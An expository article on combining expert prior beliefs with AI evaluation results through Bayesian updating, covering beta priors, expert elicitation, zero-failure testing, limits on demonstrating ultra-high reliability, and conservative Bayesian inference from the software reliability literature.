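# Bayesian updating of expert priors with AI evaluation results

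## Expert beliefs, test results and Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating is a method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. People who must decide whether an AI system is fit for release can use it to combine experts' existing beliefs about how likely the system is to fail or cause harm with the results of tests, which AI developers call evaluations. Bayes' rule, the formula behind the method, dates from the eighteenth century. Most of the techniques for applying it to safety come from software reliability, a branch of engineering that had to assess programs for nuclear plants and airliners long before chatbots needed assessment.

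Evaluations can miss rare failures because they cover far fewer queries than public use does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Suppose a model does something severely harmful once in every 10,000 uses. An evaluator who runs it 300 times has a 97% chance of seeing no such failure. At a billion uses a day, the same model produces about 100,000 of them daily.

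Anyone who concludes from those 300 clean runs that the model is safe enough must also believe, on other grounds, that it has no failures of the kind 300 runs would miss. Those grounds might include how the developer trained the model or how its predecessors behaved. The belief may be sensible. To apply Bayes' rule, the person who holds it must state it as a probability, and others can then see how much of the verdict came from the tests and how much from the belief.

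### Two kinds of uncertainty

The *failure probability* of a system is the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen use. The reliability literature calls it the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts once rejected the idea, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. The view that prevailed is that failure is still a matter of chance, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger it or when those inputs will turn up. Language models add a second source of chance because they usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request nine times and comply with the same request the tenth.

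A system's failure probability therefore depends on its *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and situations in real use. The same model can have one failure probability when schoolchildren use it and another when people try to break it.

Someone who knew for certain that a system fails once in 1,000 uses still could not say whether the next use would fail. Engineers call this *aleatory* uncertainty, which concerns what the system will do. *Epistemic* uncertainty concerns the assessor's own knowledge, such as whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

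In a standard example from Bishop and colleagues, a system handles 4,602 test uses without failing, so an assessor can claim with 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The claim assumes that every failure is detected and that each test case comes up as often in testing as it would in real use. An assessor who doubts either assumption should be less than 99% confident, but can't calculate how much less from the test result alone. Assessors usually rely on expert judgement for that, which is one reason Bishop and colleagues expect such judgement to remain part of safety assessment.

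### Bayes' rule

The rule needs a *prior*, a probability distribution stating what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the test results. It also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed results under a given hypothesis. From these it yields the *posterior*, the belief that the person should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and results D:

P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

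When there are only two hypotheses, dividing one version of this equation by the other cancels P(D) and leaves a simpler form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose an expert thinks a model is either sound, failing once in 10,000 uses, or flawed, failing once in 100. She gives "sound" a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model then passes 300 independent test runs. The probability of this is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 0.97, for a sound model and 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, for a flawed one. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so her odds that the model is sound rise to 79 to 1, a probability of just under 99%. The same result would raise a colleague's probability from 20% to 83%. If exactly one of the 300 runs had failed, that result would have been five times as probable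 for a flawed model as for a sound one, and the first expert's probability would have fallen from 80% to 44%.

If "flawed" means one failure in 1,000 uses instead of one in 100, a flawed model would pass all 300 runs with probability 0.74, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.35. The first expert moves from 80% to 84% and her colleague from 20% to 25%. Both have updated correctly on the same clean record, but they still disagree almost as much as before. The test was too short to distinguish the two hypotheses, so their conclusions depend mostly on their priors.

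### Writing a belief as a distribution

Real failure probabilities do not come in two sizes. A prior for one has to spread belief over every value from 0 to 1, and the usual choice is the *beta distribution*, a curve whose height at the value p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

The two positive numbers a and b set the shape of a beta distribution. Beta(1,1) is flat, treating all values as equally likely. The mean is a/(a+b), so Beta(1,100) expresses a belief centred just under 1%. Beta distributions are convenient because an assessor can update one on pass/fail results by adding the number of failures to a and the number of passes to b, which gives another beta distribution. The assessor can then use this posterior to find a *credible bound*, a value that the failure probability lies below with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%.

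Hardly any expert thinks in terms of a and b. Cook (2010), in *Determining distribution parameters from quantiles*, recommends asking for quantiles instead, because fewer people have a feel for variance, especially when the distribution is lopsided. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity falls below with a given probability. Two quantiles give two equations, which are enough to determine two parameters.

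An expert might believe there is a 5% chance that a system's failure probability is below 0.0513% (about 1 in 1,950) and a 95% chance that it is below 2.95% (about 1 in 34). The ratio of the larger value to the smaller is about 58. In NRC (2002), draft statistical tables from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the ratio of the same two percentiles is about 970 when a is 0.5 and b is 100, and only 13 when a is 2. A ratio of 58 corresponds to a = 1. The parameter b then sets the scale, because halving it from 100 to 50 roughly doubles both percentiles and barely changes their ratio. Setting b = 100 gives the expert's two values, so the expert's belief is Beta(1,100). In the general case, software searches for a and b, for instance with the routine that Albert documents in *Selection of Beta Prior Given Knowledge of Two Quantiles*. Cook found that such searches seem to match both quantiles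 exactly for the beta distribution, though he had not proved that they always can.

The expert supplied only two points, however, and the rest of the curve came from the beta formula. Cook's equations can fit a lognormal distribution (a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the failure probability) through the same two points just as well. The probability that the system fails more than one time in ten is about 1 in 38,000 under the beta distribution and about 1 in 240 under the lognormal, and nothing the expert said favours either. This far tail may matter most when the failure is severe. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging extreme tails and that it is hard to get even one or two points of a prior from them.

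### Asking the experts

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for turning judgements into probabilities. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a report for health-care decision makers, uses the term only for exercises that follow a protocol written in advance. This is a sensible precaution because people's stated confidence can be unreliable. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) cites studies in which as few as 65% of the ranges that people were 95% sure of contained the true value. O'Hagan also asked participants in one of his courses for an upper limit on the driving time to Heathrow airport. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people often use "95%"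 to mean no more than "very likely", so a prior fitted to an expert's stated 95th percentile may be inaccurate.

Three protocols recur in this literature. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down private judgements, commonly a median and quartiles, then discuss them with a facilitator until they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. Cooke's classical method keeps the experts' judgements separate, tests each expert on questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to those who do well. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates and revise them alone, and the organisers then combine the final figures by formula.

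O'Hagan, who works with SHELF himself, does not think anyone can say which protocol is most accurate. A proper comparison would need many real experts, random assignment, and quantities whose true values later become known. He also asks whose belief a combined distribution represents, since a weighted average may not match any participant's opinion.

### Which test results can serve as data

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk, in which expert judgement provides the prior, a new evaluation provides the data, and the estimate moves as models and tests change. But applying Bayes' rule to an evaluation result requires a likelihood, and only some results come with one.

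Pass/fail runs are the simplest case. If the runs are independent and follow the operational profile, the probability of seeing k failures in n runs is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where p is the probability of failure per run, and no further expert opinion is needed. But n runs contain n × p failures on average, so they provide little data on rare failures, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

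Several groups have tried to learn more from each test run. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a given query draws out the bad behaviour, which can be informative even if every sampled answer was harmless. They take the ten highest probabilities, fit a straight line on a suitable scale, and extend the line to query volumes beyond the test. In trials on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then reweighting the results to fit the original. Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of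 a rare event in stages, so that three successive stages with a probability of one in ten multiply to one in 1,000.

These methods extrapolate far beyond the evidence, but each holds only for a particular distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and warn that their figures are reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the forecast will be too low if real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. How likely such a gap is remains a matter of opinion, so accounting for it still requires a prior.

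Human uplift trials compare how well people perform a task, such as planning an attack in a controlled setting, with and without help from a model. The counts of successes in the two groups directly give a likelihood for the difference the model makes to those participants on that task. Applying the result to real criminals also requires judging whether they resemble the participants.

A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, is good evidence of the ability to solve such problems. Treating it as evidence about harm takes a much larger inference, because someone has to say how probable that score would be if the model were dangerous and how probable if it were not, and the benchmark does not provide either number. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores only as inputs to an estimate of risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping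 AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call the gap between a result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". They ran an IDEA exercise in which two groups of cybersecurity experts considered the same set of hacking puzzles. One group thought that a model able to solve the hard ones would help criminals write malware a good deal, while the other thought real malware work was too messy for the puzzles to reveal much. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this type would not settle the disagreement, but that uplift studies might.

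Red-team findings are the hardest to convert. A red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, so its success rate doesn't indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues say that such work shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. A single discovery shows that the failure is possible. An unsuccessful search is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed, which an expert has to estimate.

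### Safety cases

Established industries usually put these numbers in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case breaks a top-level claim into narrower claims and supports each with arguments and evidence. Touzet and colleagues add that whoever writes the case should look for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. A posterior for a failure probability can serve as the evidence for one of the narrower claims.

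The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how judgement and testing can both support a reliability claim. The plan required the software that shuts the reactor down to have a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made. The regulators accepted the new figure based on the quality of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. Large-scale testing under realistic conditions came only after they had licensed the reactor, and it supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues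 could not clearly establish how confident the assessors had been in that figure when they accepted it, or how confident the regulators had needed them to be.

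## How much the prior decides when tests show no failures

A safety test with no failures is good news, but it is also the result after which an assessor's conclusion depends most on the prior. With a beta prior, the assessor can calculate exactly how much the result should change their belief about the failure rate.

### Counting a prior in test runs

Suppose an assessor's prior for the failure probability p is Beta(a,b), and a system then fails r times in n independent runs. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood:

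p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) × p^r × (1−p)^(n−r) = p^(a+r−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−r−1)

The right-hand side again has the form of a beta distribution, so the posterior is Beta(a+r, b+n−r). Its mean is (a+r)/(a+b+n). This is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a+b), and the observed failure rate, r/n, with weights a+b and n. The prior therefore affects the mean exactly as a+b earlier runs with a failures would, and statisticians call a+b the prior's effective sample size.

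An assessor whose prior is Beta(1,9999) is in effect claiming to know as much as she would have learned from 10,000 runs with one failure, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what that claim is based on.

### Four assessors and 300 clean runs

Four hypothetical assessors watch the same model complete 300 runs without a failure. The first has a uniform prior, Beta(1,1). The second has the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5,0.5), a standard choice for people who want the data to dominate. The third, a pessimist, expects one failure in ten uses but holds that view loosely, so his prior is Beta(1,9). The fourth, an optimist, expects one failure in 10,000 uses and holds that view very firmly, so his prior is Beta(1,9999).

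| Prior | Worth in runs | Mean before testing | Mean after 300 clean runs | 95% credible bound after 300 clean runs | Mean if one of the 300 runs had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 2 | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.66% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5,0.5) | 1 | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% | 0.50% |
| Pessimist, Beta(1,9) | 10 | 10% | 0.32% | 0.96% | 0.65% |
| Optimist, Beta(1,9999) | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0097% | 0.029% | 0.019% |

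The pessimist's posterior is Beta(1,309), with a mean of 1/310. His estimate has fallen by a factor of 31 and now almost matches the one from the uniform prior. The optimist's posterior is Beta(1,10299), and her estimate has fallen by only 3%, because 300 runs add little to the 10,000 her prior was already equivalent to. The test has corrected the pessimist if he was wrong, but the optimist can't learn from a clean record that she was wrong, because she expected to see no failures.

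One failure in the 300 runs would double the estimates that a clean record gives, or triple the estimate under the Jeffreys prior, where a starts at 0.5. The optimist would still put the failure probability at about 1 in 5,000. If 33 of the 300 runs had failed, her estimate would be 0.33%, the same as the uniform prior gives after no failures at all.

The bound of 0.99% for the uniform prior is close to the one given by the Rule of Three, which puts the 95% upper limit at 3/n after n runs without a failure. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound about a third lower.

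### How many clean runs a claim requires

Under a uniform prior, the posterior after n clean runs is Beta(1, n+1), and the probability that p is below a limit L is 1 − (1−L)^(n+1). To be 99% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs 0.999^(n+1) ≤ 0.01, so n+1 must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9. The assessor therefore needs at least 4,602 clean runs, the figure that Bishop and colleagues use.

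Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this calculation after a utility company offered to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They note that the classical method, which uses no prior, requires 4,603 runs. A uniform prior therefore gives almost the same answer, but other priors can change it a lot. With a prior of Beta(1,b), the requirement is 4,603 − b clean runs, so the pessimist needs 4,594 and the optimist needs none, because she was more than 99.99% sure of the claim before any testing. The Jeffreys prior reduces the requirement to about 3,300.

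Raising the confidence level adds relatively few runs. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a report for Finland's nuclear regulator, calculates that 99.9% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 takes 6,904 clean runs and 99.99% takes 9,205. A stricter limit adds many more, since a failure probability ten times lower needs ten times as many runs. Finnish rules required a reactor's emergency shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence", which means about 460,000 clean runs at 99% confidence. Language-model evaluation sets often fall short of even the 4,602 runs needed for 99% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit.

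If a failure does occur, the assessor needs a longer test. Littlewood and Wright calculate that supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 6,635 runs in total with one failure and 8,402 with two. The first failure adds 2,033 runs and the second only 1,767. Korhonen and colleagues find this odd, because an engineer who keeps seeing failures would normally become more suspicious and ask for a larger increase after each one.

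Littlewood and Wright attribute part of the problem to how the claim is worded. A bound on the failure probability does not give the chance that the system will get through a year's work without failing. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next m runs are all clean after n clean runs is (n+1)/(n+m+1), so a system that has passed 4,602 runs still has an 18% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000. If the regulator requires an 82% chance of no failures in the next 1,000 runs, instead of a bound, the initial test is still 4,602 runs, but one failure raises the total to 9,681 and two raise it to 14,766, so each failure adds more runs than the initial test required.

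They also warn against treating the system's failure probability as 1 in 1,000 once it has passed, because the remaining 1% of belief covers everything from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure. Their calculations assume that repairing a fault never makes the software worse. They admit this is not cautious enough, since a bad repair could do unlimited damage.

### Why testing cannot support ultra-high reliability

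Some industries require failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. The usual requirement for flight-critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer could learn about such a system from watching it run without failing.

If the failure rate is constant and the prior is flat over all possible rates, the probability that a system survives a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀+t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

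The even chance depends on the prior. In the 300-run example, the uniform prior gives a 50% chance of another 300 clean runs, the Jeffreys prior 71% and the optimist's prior 97%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can disagree about how to represent ignorance, but argue that such disagreements can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. A strong enough prior can, and they calculate how strong it must be. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an assessor concludes that it has an even chance of surviving a million. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance was already 45.8% before testing, so the 1,000 hours raised it by about four percentage points.

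*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion without using priors. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

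Engineers had hoped to avoid such waits by extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. Littlewood and Strigini show that the gains diminish because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs to the required level of reliability and found that exposing the last necessary bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

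Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at ultra-high reliability would take as long as the test it was supposed to replace.

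A developer's record also helps less than one might expect. If a company's methods have met the target on all of its last ten products, and the assessor started with no view about those methods, the probability that they succeed on the eleventh is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

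None of this rules out numerical claims of modest reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not depend on ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that prohibit assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

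The same arithmetic applies to a language model that handles a billion queries a day. To average at most one severe failure a day, it needs a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per query. Starting from a uniform prior, showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion queries without a severe failure. Developers can run queries in parallel far more easily than an aircraft maker can accumulate flying hours, but a person or program must also judge each answer. Butler and Finelli point out that in software testing, judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

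### A prior that only looks pessimistic

Cukic, Gunel and colleagues (2003), in *The Theory of Software Reliability Corroboration*, proposed using beliefs formed during development to shorten the final test. They promised an economically acceptable number of runs even for systems previously considered impossible to certify. Kristiansen, Natvig and Holone give an example of this approach in *A Component-based Approach for Assessing Reliability of Compound Software*. An assessor starts with only 1% confidence that a component's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. After 6,831 runs without a failure, the assessor can be 99% confident, whereas the classical method requires 46,050 runs.

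A seemingly sceptical assessor who gives the claim a 1% chance starts with 100 times as much belief in it as an assessor with a uniform prior. The uniform prior gives the claim a probability of only 0.01%, because the range from 0 to 1 in 10,000 is a ten-thousandth of the whole scale. After 6,831 clean runs, the uniform prior leads to a probability of 49.5%, or odds of roughly 1 to 1. The first assessor's higher starting belief multiplies those odds by about 100, which gives the required 99 to 1.

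The saving also depends on how the other 99% of the prior is spread. In this example it is spread evenly between failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1. About half of it is on systems that fail more often than they work, and a few runs without a failure are enough to rule those out. Only 0.09% of the prior is on failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the range that testers find hardest to rule out. Someone with this prior therefore thinks the component is eleven times as likely to meet the target as to miss it by a factor of ten or less. An engineer who doubts that the component meets the target is unlikely to believe that.

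Suppose the assessor keeps the 1% but adds that the failure probability is certainly no higher than 1 in 1,000. Although this belief favours the component, it increases the required test to about 69,900 clean runs, because the other 99% of the probability must now fit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That is ten times as many runs as before and well above the classical figure. Kristiansen and colleagues also report that the Bayesian approach can require fewer or more tests than the classical one, depending on the prior, and conclude that any saving comes from the prior rather than the Bayesian method. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this dependence by using the least favourable prior distribution that the expert's stated beliefs allow.

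### Priors meant to express ignorance

An assessor who uses an "uninformative" prior still has to choose one, because there are several and they disagree. A uniform prior implies 90% confidence, before testing, that the system fails more than one time in ten. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule designed to give consistent answers whichever scale the assessor uses, such as the failure probability or the odds of failure. It assigns a probability of 0.64% to the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is 64 times what the uniform prior assigns. An assessor using the Jeffreys prior needs about 33,000 clean runs to be 99% confident in that claim. This is much more than 6,831, even though the starting probabilities are similar, because the Jeffreys prior also puts 1.4% on failure rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

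A prior with a and b set to zero cannot be used when the test shows no failures, even though it seems to express the most ignorance because it counts as zero runs. The posterior would be Beta(0,n), which has infinite area near zero and so is not a probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini met the same problem with failure rates per hour and used a flat prior instead, although they called it rather unrealistic.

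Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting all the available information into the prior and using the whole posterior. They warn that an analyst who combines an uninformative prior with a 95% bound to be conservative may make a worse decision. Suppose an existing system is known to fail once in 200 uses (0.5%), and a replacement has completed 300 clean runs. Under a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the replacement's failure probability is 0.99%. An analyst who treats that bound as an estimate will keep the old system, even though the replacement's mean failure probability is 0.33%.

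### Zero probabilities and conflict with the data

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a value with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the test results. If an expert rules out failure probabilities above 1 in 1,000 and the system then fails all 300 test runs, the posterior still lies entirely below 1 in 1,000. Specialists writing for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization have noticed that analysts tend to understate their uncertainty in this way, often by choosing a prior that is flat within a range and zero outside it.

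A prior can also give some probability to the software having a failure probability of exactly zero. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) says he would sometimes find this more believable than a failure rate of one in a billion hours. A designer might show by logic that a very simple program has no faults, whereas someone claiming the tiny rate accepts that there may be faults but says they almost never cause failures. Strigini and Povyakalo have developed ways to combine the probability that software is fault-free with evidence about how often it fails.

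The result also depends on how the prior treats imperfect systems. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance to a perfect system and spreads the other 50% uniformly over failure rates from 0 to 1. After 300 runs without a failure, the probability of perfection is 99.7%. If the assessor instead assumes that an imperfect system fails once in 10,000 uses, the same 300 runs raise the probability only from 50% to 51%.

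Assessors can check for *prior-data conflict*, which occurs when the result was very improbable under the prior. Under a prior of Beta(1,b), the probability of no failures in n runs is b/(b+n). For the pessimist this is 9/309, or 2.9%, so a clean record ought to make him doubt his prior. For the uniform prior it is 1/301, or 0.33%, an even sharper conflict. Both priors carry the weight of so few runs that the data overwhelm them anyway. For the optimist, the probability is 97% for a clean record, 2.9% for one or more failures, and about 1 in 1,200 for two or more. If she saw two failures, she should question the prior instead of just adding 2 to a.

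She could also prepare for that possibility with a mixture prior, which divides her belief between two distributions. *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a theorem on how such mixtures reduce conflict with the data. Suppose the optimist puts 90% on her own prior and 10% on the pessimist's. Two failures in 300 runs would then raise the weight on the pessimist's distribution from 10% to 79%, and her estimate would be 0.77%, compared with 0.029% without the mixture. After 300 clean runs, the mixture gives 0.011%, close to the 0.0097% she would get from her own prior alone.

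Neither precaution helps if the optimist is wrong but the tests show no failures. A record without failures is most probable under the priors that are most confident in the system, so it can never conflict with a prior for being too optimistic.

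## Conservative Bayesian inference: the worst prior an expert's beliefs allow

In the component example of Kristiansen and colleagues, the only belief the assessor had stated was an initial 1% confidence that the component met the target of 1 in 10,000. Spreading the other 99% evenly was a mathematical convenience. If that 99% had been just above the target instead, the clean record would have been almost equally probable whether or not the component met the target, and the assessor's confidence would still have been 1%.

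In *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, instead of choosing between such curves. She then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs, updates each one by Bayes' rule and reports the worst result. Statisticians call this set of priors a *credal set*. It usually has infinitely many members, so she needs a mathematical argument to find the worst one.

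Bishop and colleagues worked out such an argument in 2011, partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B. At one stage, the assessors there seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this could ever be justified.

### The worst case before any testing

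Suppose an expert will state only that she has confidence 1−x that the failure probability is below y. The rest of the safety case needs a single number, the chance that the system fails on its next use, which is the mean of her prior. Her statement allows many means. To find the largest, move all her belief as far towards failure as the statement permits. The part below y goes to y itself, and the remaining x goes to 1, which means certain failure. The mean is then

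(1−x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The formula treats x and y alike, but the doubt x is usually much larger in practice. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses must still accept a worst-case failure probability of about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the result was too conservative to be useful in practice when it rests on prior beliefs alone.

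The worst-case prior does, however, reflect a real risk with new systems, which is that a confident safety claim may be badly wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an aircraft whose certifiers are 99% confident that it will have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, and certain that it will have at most one in 1,000. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next flight is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would barely reduce it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong such assessments can be, and suggest studying how often safety claims have failed and by how much.

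### The worst case after clean runs

A single run without failure rules out a failure probability of 1, so the worst prior has to change once testing begins. Bishop and colleagues proved that it still puts all its probability on two points. The probability 1−x stays at y, and the remaining x moves from 1 to some value z between y and 1.

The worst prior needs only two points. If the expert spreads her x over a range of failure probabilities, a clean record shifts it towards the lower end of that range, which can't happen if all of it is on one value. Replacing any spread with a single point that makes the clean record equally probable therefore always makes the next failure look more likely.

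After n clean runs, the mean failure probability is

[(1−x)(1−y)ⁿ × y + x(1−z)ⁿ × z] / [(1−x)(1−y)ⁿ + x(1−z)ⁿ]

and the worst z is the one that makes this largest. A z close to 1 does little damage, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed during the test. A z just above y survives the test but is hardly worse than y. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation for the value in between:

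x(1−z)ⁿ⁺¹ / [(n+1)z − ny − 1] = (1−x)(1−y)ⁿ

A computer has to solve this numerically, but when x is small the answer is close to y + 1/n. The worst case is a failure rate that the test had a fair chance of missing.

Take an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. After 50 clean runs, the worst z is about 0.020. A system that fails that often passes 50 runs with probability 0.36, compared with 0.975 for one that fails once in 2,000. Updating cuts the weight on z from 1% to 0.37%, and the mean is 0.000573. Bishop and colleagues tabulated the worst case for three levels of confidence in the same bound:

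| Clean runs | 90% confident | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000689 | 0.000537 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

For the expert with 99% confidence, the first 50 runs reduce the worst case by a factor of 18. With a uniform prior, the same 50 runs would give a mean of 1/52, or about 0.019, which is more than 30 times the expert's reduced worst case. The expert's low figure therefore comes mostly from the expert's statement, and the runs remove most of the doubt about that statement.

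An expert needs more clean runs when their doubt is greater or the claim is stricter. For example, an expert who is 80% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 clean runs to bring the worst-case failure probability down to 1 in 10,000.

The worst-case estimate never falls below y, however many clean runs the test includes. The expert hasn't said how her 99% is distributed between 0 and 0.0005, so the worst prior puts all of it at 0.0005 and none at any lower value. An operator who needs a claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore can't reach it by testing from this expert's statement.

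Bishop and colleagues accept that most experts would find this unreasonable, since a very long clean record ought to suggest a very low failure probability. One remedy is to ask the expert for a second point. If she adds that she is 80% confident the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the worst case after 1,000 clean runs falls from 0.000504 to about 0.00016. There is still a floor, now at 0.0001. To lower it much further, she would have to quantify her confidence that the failure probability is extremely small, and experts are bad at such judgements.

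### A chance that the software has no faults

The floor disappears if the expert gives some chance that the system has no faults, which would make its failure probability exactly zero. The worst prior then has three points. One is at zero. Its prior weight is that chance, and clean runs increase its weight relative to the other two without limit. Suppose the expert who is 99% confident in the bound of 0.0005 also puts the chance of no faults at 50%. After 1,000 clean runs, her worst case is about 0.00019 instead of 0.000504. If she puts that chance at 90%, it is 0.000032.

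Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that an assessor can make useful predictions from the chance of fault-freeness alone. Call it P. The worst prior puts P at zero and the rest at a single value q, and after n clean runs the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

[P + (1−P)(1−q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1−P)(1−q)ⁿ]

where q takes whatever value makes the chance lowest. If P is 50% and a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of the system in question, the chance of a second clean year is at least 83%. If P is 90%, it is at least 97%. Over the next ten years the two figures fall to 60% and 93%. As the period grows they approach P but never go below it, because fault-free software doesn't wear out.

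The usual alternative spreads the remaining 1−P evenly over all failure probabilities. This has the same weakness as the even spread in the component example, and Strigini and Povyakalo call its caution "deceptive". With P at 50% and 300 clean runs, the even spread gives a 0.17% chance of any failure in the next 300, while the worst-case prior gives 17%.

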